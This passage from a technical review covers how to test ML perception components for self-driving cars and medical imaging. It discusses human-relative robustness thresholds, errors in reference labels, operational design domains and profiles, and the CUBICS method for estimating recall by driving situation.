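| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The limits for accuracy range from 0.48 to 0.98 across alterations, so Δv does not fully capture how hard an image is to recognise, and each alteration needs its own experiment. The limits also depend on the source of the images. For frost, t_c fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the team used the small, blurry pictures from another data set, CIFAR-10.

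Two requirements follow for a component:

- Correctness-preservation: on altered images with Δv up to t_c, the component must be at least as accurate as on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: on altered images with Δv up to t_p, it must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is minimal. This test needs no reference labels, because it only compares the component's answers with each other.

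Both requirements compare a model with itself, so they set no minimum level of accuracy. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, the network ResNet50 was correct on only a third of the original images and a third of the brightened ones, so it satisfied correctness-preservation. A detector that never reports a pedestrian would pass the prediction test perfectly, because its answer would never change. The requirements are useful only alongside a separate requirement for performance on the original images.

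Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but the classifiers did better than this suggests. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent, a drop of 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. A model passed only if its drop plus 1.645 standard deviations was zero or less. With a standard deviation that large, even a model with no drop would have failed. To pass, it would have had to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which is impossible for a model that is already right on 99.53 per cent of the clean images.

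Among seven classifiers for CIFAR-10, one had the second-smallest loss of accuracy when images were compressed but changed its answers most often. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed that instability.

These classifiers are now several years old. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 alterations, 16 object categories and 21 models. The models included vision transformers that were then among the best, and the tests covered the full range of Δv from 0 to 1. No model matched human accuracy throughout, and the gap was widest for blur. But under Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85, and they kept their answers more consistently than people did at every level of Δv.

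Training also narrowed the gap. When Shen and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images, its average accuracy under one kind of blur rose from 0.47 to 0.65. The gap may be even smaller in models released since early 2024. Either way, engineers can run the same check on any new model.

Shen and colleagues also found that four kinds of digital noise affected people in nearly the same way, but most models performed better with some kinds than others. Engineers can therefore reuse a human limit across similar kinds of noise, but they must test the model on each kind.

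### Where people see badly, or the sensor is not a camera

The 2020 paper treats human performance as part of the minimum that people may expect of a component. A car must detect what a person can see, but this does not mean it may miss whatever a person would miss. On an unlit road, for example, a driver may fail to see someone in dark clothing. If human sight fully defined correctness, a car that also missed that person would have made no error. Engineers therefore need another source of requirements for unlit roads, such as the distance at which the component must detect a person so that the controller can stop the car. Shen and colleagues' results under heavy noise suggest that better-than-human recognition is at least possible in some conditions.

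Even as a minimum, the human limits are only approximate. Participants saw a still picture for a fifth of a second, while a driver can look for longer and notice movement. The researchers chose the short exposure to make the comparison with neural networks fair, but an emergency-braking system should be compared with what an attentive driver would see. In other ways the task was easier than driving. Participants knew what to look for, and the 2022 experiment had only two possible answers, so they could guess correctly half the time.

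Digital filters also don't fully reproduce night or fog. Fog hides a distant person more than a near one, but both studies altered existing photographs without accounting for distance. Shen and colleagues state that their measure covers only pixel-level changes. The two studies therefore give little direct evidence about real foggy roads. To set a limit for a real foggy road, researchers would have to test people and components on the same road in the same fog.

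The measure of visual change does not apply to radar echoes, and people have no natural ability to recognise pedestrians in them. Asking people to interpret radar data on a screen would test how well they read the display. A better option is to apply the human standard to the whole component. If an attentive driver could see a person, at least one of the car's sensors must detect them. The camera may then miss a pedestrian in fog as long as the radar detects them.

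For the radar alone, engineers can use physical facts as the standard. They can place an object at a measured distance and check whether the radar reports it there. Anyone who doubts the distance can measure it again.

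## Reference labels and the errors in them

Once engineers have defined a correct output, someone must give every test input a reference label. Most of these labels are human judgments, and people do not always give the same answer twice. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) examines this problem using web pages. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes one experiment in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they agreed with their own earlier labels 81.7 per cent of the time. In a statistical test, the changes made by six of the nine were too lopsided to be random slips, which suggests that their idea of the category had shifted.

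Kulesza and colleagues call this shift concept evolution. To reduce its effects, they let people sort items into named groups within "yes" and "no". Someone labelling pictures of cats could, for instance, keep a group for cat posters and label each new poster the same way. People labelled more consistently with this tool. Shahbeigi and Hawkins connect the experiment to safety requirements, because when no requirement defines "pedestrian", each labeller applies their own definition. The nine people in the experiment judged web pages, so their results can't be used to estimate the error rate in driving data, but they clearly show that even an expert's label can change.

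### Where labels come from

Labels differ in how much care goes into them and in what information they draw on:

| Source of the label | Example | Does it use information the component lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | Someone draws a box around each pedestrian in a camera image | No |
| Several annotators and a vote | Eleven people say whether a box contains a pedestrian | No |
| Expert adjudication | Two radiologists read a scan, and a third settles disputes | No |
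| A better sensor | A three-dimensional scan checks a flat dental X-ray | Yes, unless the component also receives the scan |
| A later fact | A biopsy identifies a skin lesion | Yes |

Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, call a reference independent if people determine it without access to the tested component's input data. By that definition, only the last two rows can be independent. Voting removes one person's mistakes, but if a pedestrian is barely visible in the image, all eleven annotators may overlook them. Voting also hides disagreement, as *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out, while a model trained on a single annotator's labels learns that person's version of the standard.

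Labels produced without seeing a component's output can still depend on the same input. For *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, two senior radiologists read 229 CT examinations without seeing the AI's results, and a third decided any case they couldn't agree on. They looked at the AI's results only later, for a separate analysis of errors. The AI's mistakes therefore couldn't influence the labels, but the radiologists and the AI worked from the same scans.

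Labellers often save time by letting a model draft the labels, and may leave its mistakes in place. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* used a model to draft tumour outlines for the training scans, but had two expert radiologists outline the tumours in the test scans from scratch.

For some driving tasks, it is easy to get reference labels from later events. If a component predicts where a pedestrian will walk, the true path is known a few seconds later, as the National Academies note. However, a later outcome can be the wrong label for the task being measured. Two of the dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed labelled X-rays by how treatment had turned out three or nine years later, which tests a forecast of recovery rather than detection of the disease.

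### False labels and missing labels

Suppose a detector has a true recall of 0.99. The test set has 10,000 "pedestrian" labels, but 2 per cent of them mark something else, such as a shadow or a litter bin. The detector finds 9,702 of the 9,800 real pedestrians and correctly reports none at the other 200 labels. Its measured recall is 9,702 / 10,000, or about 0.970.

Suppose the images show 10,000 people and the annotators omit the hardest 2 per cent to see, such as distant figures in deep shade. The detector finds 99 per cent of the 9,800 labelled people and none of the 200 omitted ones. Its measured recall is 0.99, but its true recall is 9,702 / 10,000, or 0.9702.

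| Label error | Real people | Labels | Found | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels mark nothing real | 9,800 | 10,000 | 9,702 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| 200 people have no label | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,702 | 0.990 | 0.970 |

False labels make the detector look worse than it is, and engineers will find them when they inspect its apparent misses. Missing labels are more dangerous when the detector overlooks the same people as the annotators, because there is then neither a label nor a detection to inspect. If the detector had found the 200 omitted people, they would have appeared as false alarms and somebody could have checked them.

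### Errors in driving data

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used collection of street images. Annotators first drew a box around every human they could find. For each box, eleven people then said whether it showed a real human, and eleven said what the person was doing. The team compared the new labels with the 896 original pedestrian labels in 1,497 of the images.

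The number of errors depends on which pedestrians are counted. Of the people whom the annotators' answers made at least 50 per cent likely to be pedestrians, 228 had no label and 156 had a badly placed box. At a threshold of 80 per cent, the counts fall to 97 and 109. These counts exclude people less than 25 pixels tall and those in areas originally marked "don't care". Penquitt and colleagues put the share of missed pedestrians at 18 to 49 per cent, but they treat a badly placed box as a miss. If only people with no label count as missed, the share at the 80 per cent threshold is 97 out of 993, or about 10 per cent.

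Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended the work to all object classes and three more data sets. Experts then searched 500 or 600 images from each set for objects without labels:

| Data set | Missing from the original labels | Missing from the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
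| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

KITTI's 41.5 per cent includes objects that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled in "don't care" areas, so not all of the omissions were mistakes. Wrong class labels were much rarer than missing objects, at about 1 to 4 per cent.

The same study gives some evidence that detectors learn the annotators' omissions. YOLOv8-L, a detector fine-tuned on KITTI's original labels, had a mean average precision of 0.75 on those labels but only 0.27 on the corrected ones. Fine-tuning had probably taught it to ignore objects the annotators had missed. The score of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 0.29 to 0.39. The corrections therefore reversed the order of these two detectors on KITTI, although Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the ranking of detectors stays largely stable across the four data sets.

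### Shared errors in medical imaging

Medical researchers have studied shared errors more closely, because a biopsy or a better scan can expose them. Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed 44 studies of AI that detects apical periodontitis, inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 studies, the labels were human readings of the same images the AI received, and in one the source of the labels was impossible to determine. Only six used independent evidence suited to detection.

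Readings of dental X-rays are not very reliable. In one comparison that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, two specialists read 1,717 X-rays and disagreed on 22 per cent of the teeth. Many lesions also don't show up on a flat X-ray, so better agreement would not solve the problem. In a study of 67 teeth from human cadavers, people reading a single digital X-ray found 27 per cent of the lesions confirmed by tissue samples. With three-dimensional scans, they found 89 per cent. A model that copied the X-ray readers perfectly would have a recall of 1 when measured against their labels, but would miss nearly three-quarters of the lesions.

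One commercial product has been tested against both kinds of label. Its recall was 92.3 per cent on 60 teeth when two people reading the same X-rays supplied the labels, and 47.9 per cent on 339 teeth when the labels came from three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in their patients and design, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the labels.

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, tested whether people and models fail on the same images. They trained five types of neural network on magnified photographs of skin lesions, and all five got the same 823 images wrong. Random errors would have produced about three such images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, judged 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right. Their diagnoses matched the labels 66.2 per cent of the time on the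 images the networks had got right and 29.6 per cent on those they had got wrong.

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Tissue examination had confirmed 245 of the 254 difficult-image labels that the team could trace. If dermatologists had labelled the photographs by eye, some of the networks' errors would probably have matched the labels and been counted as correct. The number would depend on how often dermatologists and networks gave the same wrong diagnosis for a lesion.

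### Correcting a score for known label error

If engineers know how common label errors are, they can try to adjust the score. Let e be the share of labels that mark nothing real. If the component stays silent on all of them, then:

true recall = measured recall / (1 − e)

In the first example this gives the correct value, 0.9702 / 0.98 = 0.99. Engineers can estimate e by rechecking a random sample of labels, but small uncertainties in e matter when recall is this high. If the recheck shows only that e is between 1 and 3 per cent, true recall could be anywhere from 0.98 to 1, and the true miss rate from 2 per cent to zero.

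Missing labels are harder to correct for. Let m be the share of real pedestrians whom the annotators omit, and s the share of those omitted people whom the component finds. If there are no false labels:

true recall = measured recall × (1 − m) + s × m

Alkhattab and Bokhary apply an equivalent formula to dental X-rays. They use a measured recall of 0.90 and take m = 0.73 from the cadaver study. They assume that the model flags lesions the readers missed at the same rate as teeth the readers called healthy, so they set s to 0.02. True recall is then 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 0.26. They present this as a scenario rather than a corrected score because s cannot be determined from the readers' labels. The true s may be lower if the model shares the readers' blind spots, or higher if it uses details that people overlook.

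Reviewers must therefore recheck cases where the label and the component agree. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* reports such a check on a model that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Three epidemiologists re-scored 84 images blind. They judged the model correct on 6 of its 11 apparent false alarms and 3 of its 33 apparent misses. Correcting only those labels would have improved the model's score. But the panel also disagreed with the original label on 5 of 20 images that both the annotators and the model had classified as negative. A recheck limited to disagreements would have missed all five, though 20 images are too few to give a reliable rate.

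Automatic searches for label errors have a similar weakness. They usually run a detector, and people then review the places where its output differs from the labels. In the 2025 KITTI study, such methods missed up to 66 per cent of the label errors, mainly because the detectors never proposed a box in the right place. Careless relabelling can also add errors. When annotators answered only "Is the object a pedestrian?", they introduced several hundred. Asking separately whether the object was human and what it was doing gave better labels but cost more.

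### Keeping the spread of answers

A majority vote gives the same label whether six of eleven annotators answer "yes" or all eleven do. A soft label keeps the proportion, here 0.55 or 1. Suppose two pedestrians have these soft labels, and a detector finds the clear one but misses the doubtful one. With majority-vote labels, its recall is 0.5. Weighting each pedestrian by its soft label raises the recall to 1 / 1.55, or about 0.65. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that several common metrics already have versions that accept such probabilities.

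*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes comparing a model with the range of experts' answers. In its analysis, experts often differed more from each other than the models differed from the experts' consensus, so a model's score could depend heavily on which expert supplied the labels. Using the range is fairer to the model, but a model that makes the same errors as all the experts would still score well.

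Soft labels are informative only if annotators judge for themselves. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class for each object and measured how much this swayed them. For kitchen objects in COCO, proposing a class raised its share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced the effect to 7.2 points. They found little or no such bias in KITTI. Soft labels also cannot help with a pedestrian whom nobody marked, because annotators vote only on objects already marked.

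Weighting misses by annotator agreement can mislead when the result supports a safety claim. Suppose 3 of 11 annotators recognise a dim figure as a person. If the figure is a person, a weight of 3/11 makes the miss count for less, although the collision would be just as bad.

### Medicine's rules for a reference standard

In medicine, the reference standard is the method researchers use to establish whether a patient has a condition. CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, replaced "ground truth" with this term in 2024 because labels may be uncertain. STARD-AI, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires researchers to describe their reference standard. *TRIAGE* recommends that they also measure agreement between labellers and repeat the evaluation under other plausible labels. It warns that doctors may underdiagnose a disease in some groups of patients,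 and that a model that repeats their mistakes can then look accurate for those groups.

Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish a reference's independence from its accuracy and its construct validity. For a camera-only detector, lidar could supply labels that are independent of the camera image. Those labels would still be inaccurate for people beyond the lidar's range, and they would not show whether the car could hit the person. If the detector also uses lidar, the labels are no longer independent.

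Blinding the labellers to the component's output is useful, but it does not prevent errors that arise because the labellers and the component use the same image. Labels made from that image are adequate for claims about what is visible in it, such as that the detector finds people whom an attentive viewer could see, but they cannot support a claim about everyone in the road.

Even a biopsy needs somebody to interpret it, and *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* reports only moderate agreement on skin samples. Doctors also tend to biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so a test set of biopsied lesions may contain few of the dangerous ones that nobody suspected.

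### The smallest error rate a test can establish

Suppose a requirement allows a miss rate of 0.1 per cent. In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues estimated from 200 images that their corrected KITTI labels still omitted about 0.5 per cent of pedestrians. A detector that found every labelled pedestrian would have a measured miss rate of zero. By the formula for missing labels, its true recall would be 0.995 + 0.005s. Because s is unknown, the true miss rate could be anywhere from zero to five times the limit. Testing on more images with the same kind of labels would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow this range.

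False labels, by contrast, can make a detector look worse than it is. If 0.5 per cent of the labels marked nothing real, even a perfect detector would appear to miss 0.5 per cent of pedestrians and fail the test. Engineers can correct for this by inspecting each apparent miss, which is manageable when there are few.

Engineers need either more complete labels or independent evidence about s to get below the limit set by missing labels. If lidar or later frames showed that the detector finds at least 90 per cent of the people whom annotators omit, the unmeasured misses would be at most 0.05 per cent of all pedestrians. A detector with no measured misses would then meet the requirement, provided that the same people are not also missing from the lidar data or later frames.

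## The operating conditions to which a performance figure applies

Even with perfect labels, a recall of 0.95 describes only the people in the test images. If all the images show dry city streets at noon, the figure doesn't show how well the system will detect people on a country road on a wet night. To apply a test result to real driving, engineers must know which conditions the system may operate in and how often it will encounter each one. They record the permitted conditions in the operational design domain and the frequencies in the operational profile.

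### Which conditions are allowed

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system should work. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) quotes the car industry's usual definition, from the standard SAE J3016. The definition covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. For example, a maker might specify city streets, by day and night, in any weather except fog. The maker then claims nothing about the detector's recall in fog, but the car must still recognise fog and respond safely.

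Engineers can also define the domain through the data that reach the model. Pai uses the term for a description of the model's input space, and Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) characterise the domain through data for aviation in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the boundaries drawn for the system and for the data do not always match. For example, when a car leaves a tunnel onto a clear road at midday, the road may be well inside the car's domain, but the camera image can turn almost white, unlike any image in the test data.

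The same paper adds that developers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) studied an automotive supplier that faced this difficulty when it tried to define the operating context for its perception functions.

### How often each condition occurs

Two fleets can have the same operational design domain but encounter its conditions at very different rates. The operational profile gives the probability of each condition or input in real use. It is an established tool for testing conventional software, but in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues said they knew of only two earlier works that had explicitly used one to test machine-learning components.

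The profile supplies P(x) in Pai's formula for the probability of a wrong output, which adds up the frequencies of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. Those frequencies depend on where and how people use the system. To make the sum manageable, engineers group inputs into situations. If P(s) is the frequency of situation s and λ(s) the failure probability within it, then:

P(failure) = the sum over all situations s of P(s) × λ(s)

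For example, take a detector that misses 2 per cent of people by day and 10 per cent by night:

| Where the detector runs | Share of encounters at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime shuttle | 5% | 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4% |
| Evenly balanced test set | 50% | 0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 10% = 6.0% |
| Night taxi | 80% | 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.4% |

The model is the same in all three rows. The test set gives the wrong figure for both vehicles, and such sets are common. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) states that developers normally balance their training data across categories because they want the model to do well in all of them.

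Zhao and colleagues measured how much weighting by the operational profile changes an estimated error rate. They divided the inputs into small cells and estimated how often a classifier was wrong on slightly varied inputs within each cell. For handwritten digits, the average over cells was 10.7 per cent without weighting and 3.7 per cent with it. For an artificial set of points, weighting raised the figure from 0.30 to 0.49 per cent because the errors lay where inputs were most common. For small photographs of objects, weighting made almost no difference.

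For recall, the frequencies must refer to encounters with people, not to hours of driving or numbers of images. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) counted images and people in BDD100K, a large collection of labelled driving images. Of the test images they sorted by road type and time of day, 11 per cent showed highways at night, but these contained less than 1 per cent of the people. A profile based on images would give highways at night about 15 times too much weight in recall.

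Engineers can estimate the profile from unlabelled data. For example, a company could record a year of driving in a new city, work out how often each situation occurs there, and combine those frequencies with miss rates measured elsewhere, provided those rates also hold in the new city.

### How CUBICS works

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this formula into a method for updating performance estimates with data from the field. One source of such data is "shadow mode", in which a component runs in a vehicle without influencing its behaviour. The method has five steps:

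1. Engineers choose the conditions that divide the operational design domain, such as rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. Each combination is a situation, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 here.
2. In each situation they count the successes r and the failures s. For recall, a success is a person found and a failure is a person missed.
3. They turn the counts into belief, r / (r + s + 2), disbelief, s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty, 2 / (r + s + 2), which always add up to one. The estimated recall is the belief plus half the uncertainty.
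4. If the situation itself is uncertain, they share out each observation. When the car is 80 per cent likely to be in rain and 20 per cent likely to be in dry weather, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures for rain and 0.2 to those for dry weather.
5. They multiply each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs, and add up the results.

The third step has the same effect as adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the real counts. With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimated recall is 0.5. As data accumulate, the imaginary observations affect the estimate less. Engineers can replace the even split with another starting assumption if they have grounds for one.

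Herd and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 simulated observations across eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The simulation could not test those assumptions because it drew every failure independently, kept the rates fixed and always identified the situation correctly.

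### The test on street images

Herd and colleagues then trained YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on BDD100K and divided the validation images by weather and time of day. For people, they report:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
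| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

The last estimate is (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 0.250. The pooled recall barely reflects this low value, because only 22 of the 24,650 people were in such fog. Removing them would raise the pooled recall only from 0.6532 to 0.6536.

When Herd and colleagues combined the situations by frequency, they got 0.653 again. This was bound to happen, because the frequencies came from the same images as the counts. The combined estimate had 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled one, though at 0.0017 it was still small. The method becomes more useful when the component will run somewhere with different frequencies. If a tenth of encounters with people occur in fog at dawn or dusk, and the rest resemble the data set as a whole, then:

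overall recall = 0.9 × 0.653 + 0.1 × 0.250 ≈ 0.61

Fog would now account for about 19 per cent of all misses, compared with 0.2 per cent in the data set, even though the overall figure drops only from 0.65 to 0.61. The overall figure also does not show that the detector would miss three out of four people crossing in fog. Engineers therefore need the separate estimates as well as the total, for instance to decide whether to exclude fog from the operational design domain.

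The absolute level of these recalls is harder to interpret because it depends on the confidence threshold and on how closely a box must overlap the person, and Herd and colleagues state neither. In *Robustness Enhancement of Object Detection in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2021), for example, another detector found 80.0 per cent of the labelled people in BDD100K under a loose overlap rule and 60.2 per cent under a stricter one.

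### Twenty-two people, perhaps in one photograph

CUBICS treats each person in a situation as a separate trial with the same chance of a miss. If this held for the 22 people in fog, the true recall could plausibly lie between about 0.10 and 0.44. But people in one photograph share the same light and lens, and often the same distance from the car, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss others.

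According to Becker and colleagues, BDD100K's validation set contains 13 foggy images, only one of which shows dawn or dusk. If Herd and colleagues used only that set, as they describe, all 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk were in a single photograph. Dirt on the windscreen or a distant crowd could then explain most of the 17 misses.

This is somewhat uncertain because Herd and colleagues' counts add up to 24,650 people, whereas *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) lists 13,262 pedestrians in the validation set. Herd and colleagues do not explain the difference.

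The formula for uncertainty gives 0.083 whether the 22 people appear in one photograph or in 22. If engineers counted the photograph as one trial, the uncertainty would be 2 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left fog out of its tests on BDD100K because 13 images could not be representative. The estimate of 0.250 is thus a good reason to collect more images of fog, or to keep the car out of fog until more are collected, but it is weak evidence of the detector's recall in fog. The figure of 0.61 for a foggy place is therefore weak evidence too.

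### Evidence in the wrong situation

Performance estimates for rare situations are also sensitive to mistakes about the weather. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved evidence from clear daytime into two harder situations, snowy nights and fog, and the estimates for both became too optimistic. The effect was moderate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, but it was visible in fog even when little evidence was moved.

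Misplacing even a small share of the evidence can change an estimate substantially. In the counts from Herd and colleagues, if 1 per cent of the clear-daytime evidence, about 42 people, is wrongly placed under fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall there rises from 0.25 to about 0.51. Herd and colleagues write that uncertainty increases as more evidence is misplaced, but by their formula it falls in the situation that receives the evidence, here from 0.083 to 0.030, even though the estimate has become less accurate.

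The fourth step, sharing out observations, has a similar effect. If the car's weather sensor always assigns 20 per cent probability to fog on clear days, the observations from each clear day count partly towards fog. Where fog is rare, these can outweigh the observations made in real fog. Engineers could prevent this by counting only observations made when the situation is nearly certain, but they would have to discard the rest.

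### Whether the chosen conditions are the ones that matter

Reweighting by frequency assumes that recall within each situation is the same in the test as in the place of use. A detector might find 80 per cent of people in light clothing at night and 40 per cent of those in dark clothing. If the test images contain equal numbers of both, its recall at night is 0.60. In a town where four out of five people wear dark clothing at night, it is 0.48. An engineer who divides the data only by weather and time of day would still predict 0.60, however accurately they had measured the frequency of night driving. Herd and colleagues mention dark clothing at night as a cause of clustered misses, but they do not treat it as a separate situation.

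Becker and colleagues offer a way to check which divisions matter. They ran a small detector, YOLOv10-Nano, on BDD100K and recorded its recall, false alarms and precision for vehicles at every confidence threshold. They then measured how far apart these curves were in different conditions, and compared the result with the difference between two samples from the same condition, which reflects chance:

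| Comparison | Distance between the curves | Largest distance within one condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day and overcast, rainy or snowy day | 0.41 to 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Clear day and clear, rainy or snowy night | 1.77 to 2.36 | 0.44 |
| City street and highway, both by day | 1.14 | 0.29 |

For this detector, dividing daytime images by road type would have exposed a clear difference that dividing by weather and time of day does not show. Dividing them by weather would have left less data in each group for little benefit. The experiment used a different detector and class of object, so it does not show that Herd and colleagues chose the wrong conditions for detecting people. Engineers can run the same comparison on their own detector before choosing how to divide the data.

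Recall may also differ between two situations partly because people are further from the camera in one of them. In the images that Becker and colleagues used, 74 per cent of the people on highways by day were less than 32 pixels tall in the detector's input, compared with 35 per cent in residential areas at night.

CUBICS gives every person the same weight, so missing a distant figure behind a fence counts as much as missing a child directly ahead. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A recall of 0.25 in fog could mean that the detector misses only people far away, whom the car can still detect later, or that it also misses people just in front of the bumper. Splitting each situation by distance or weighting each person by the danger of missing them would help to distinguish these cases, but either would require more data.

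### How finely to divide the domain

Adding conditions makes each situation more uniform but leaves less evidence about it. Ten conditions with three values each produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations, so the 24,650 people in the BDD100K test would average fewer than one per two situations. Most estimates would then depend on the starting assumption. For the 22 people in fog, estimated recall already ranges from 0.217 under a pessimistic assumption to 0.283 under an optimistic one. For clear daytime, the same change moves the estimate by less than 0.001.

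Zhao and colleagues use far smaller and more numerous cells, and propose testing only the most frequent ones until they cover, say, 99 per cent of use. Testing only these cells keeps the work manageable, but if engineers cautiously assume that the model always fails in the rest, the untested 1 per cent adds one percentage point to the estimated failure probability. If the requirement allows a miss rate of only 0.1 per cent, no result in the tested cells could then satisfy it.

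Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, which use evidence from similar situations to help estimate performance where data are sparse. An estimate for fog at dusk could draw on data from fog at other times of day. This helps if fog has much the same effect at any hour, but the estimate will be misleading if low sun makes the effect of fog worse.

Engineers can also use a less demanding measure, situation coverage, which is the share of listed situations that appear in the tests at all. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle that must overtake an over-wide lorry. If nobody wrote a requirement for this, tests derived from the requirements will not include it, but a separate list of road situations might. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found situation coverage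 in 6 of 26 publications and requirements coverage in 12.

Covering every combination soon becomes impossible, so Sahu and Carlan use a weaker measure called k-projection coverage. With k = 2, every pair of values from two different conditions must appear somewhere in the data. The ten conditions above have only 405 such pairs, and a single image covers 45 of them. Some combinations, such as Sahu and Carlan's example of sunshine, snow and a rainbow together, are too unlikely to be worth pursuing. Data that cover every pair may still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a wet road, darkness and oncoming headlights.

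A test set with good coverage is not necessarily representative. The test generator in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) is designed to spread tests almost evenly across situations, which helps to find faults in rare ones. As with the evenly balanced test set above, the raw failure rate does not reflect how often each situation occurs in operation. Engineers must reweight it by the operational profile before using it to estimate failures on the road.

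### Conditions nobody listed

The frequencies in CUBICS add up to one over the situations that engineers have defined, so any other condition has a weight of zero. If a share q of encounters falls outside the list, then:

true recall = (1 − q) × recall in listed situations + q × recall in unlisted situations

If recall is 0.95 in the listed situations and q is 2 per cent, the true recall could be from 0.931 to 0.951. More testing in the listed situations does not narrow this range.

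The share q can be large even in a well-known data set. Herd and colleagues name clear, overcast, rainy, snowy and foggy weather. Becker and colleagues count another 1,895 of the 10,000 validation images, or 19 per cent, labelled "partly cloudy" or "undefined". Most of these probably show ordinary weather, but the labels are not enough to confirm it. A "none of the above" category would at least let engineers measure q and examine what falls into it, but it would not reveal conditions the labellers missed, such as a slightly misaligned camera.

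### Change over time

Machine learning usually assumes that the input distribution stays fixed, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes. Drift is a change that makes earlier evidence less representative of current use, and the remedy depends on what changed.

Sometimes only the frequencies of the situations change, for example when a taxi company extends its service into the night. Engineers can then keep the recall for each situation and recalculate the overall recall. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously from incoming data, with a statistical test to detect sudden changes.

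Recall within a situation can also change, perhaps because a camera lens ages or electric scooters become popular. Updating the situation frequencies does not correct for this, so engineers need new labelled evidence. CUBICS responds slowly in such cases because it gives old and new observations equal weight. If a detector has found 90 per cent of 10,000 people and its recall then falls to 0.60, the estimate after another 1,000 people is still 0.87. Herd and colleagues plan to give old evidence less weight. An estimate from the latest 1,000 people alone would show the full fall, but might leave no evidence for rare situations.

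Retraining the model is a third kind of change. The new version can fail on different inputs, so the old counts no longer apply, and engineers must test it again in every situation.

Labels for recent data are slow and expensive to produce, so Becker and colleagues built a monitor that works without them. It uses the detector's internal signals for a single image to predict recall, false alarms and precision under the current conditions. For people in BDD100K, its average error was 0.036, compared with 0.059 for a method that always predicted average performance. A simpler monitor that used only image brightness had an error of 0.041, so most of the improvement may come from distinguishing day from night. Becker and colleagues trained both monitors on known conditions, so the results don't show whether either would detect a drop in recall caused by something new, such as the scooters.

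## Weighting errors by the harm they can cause

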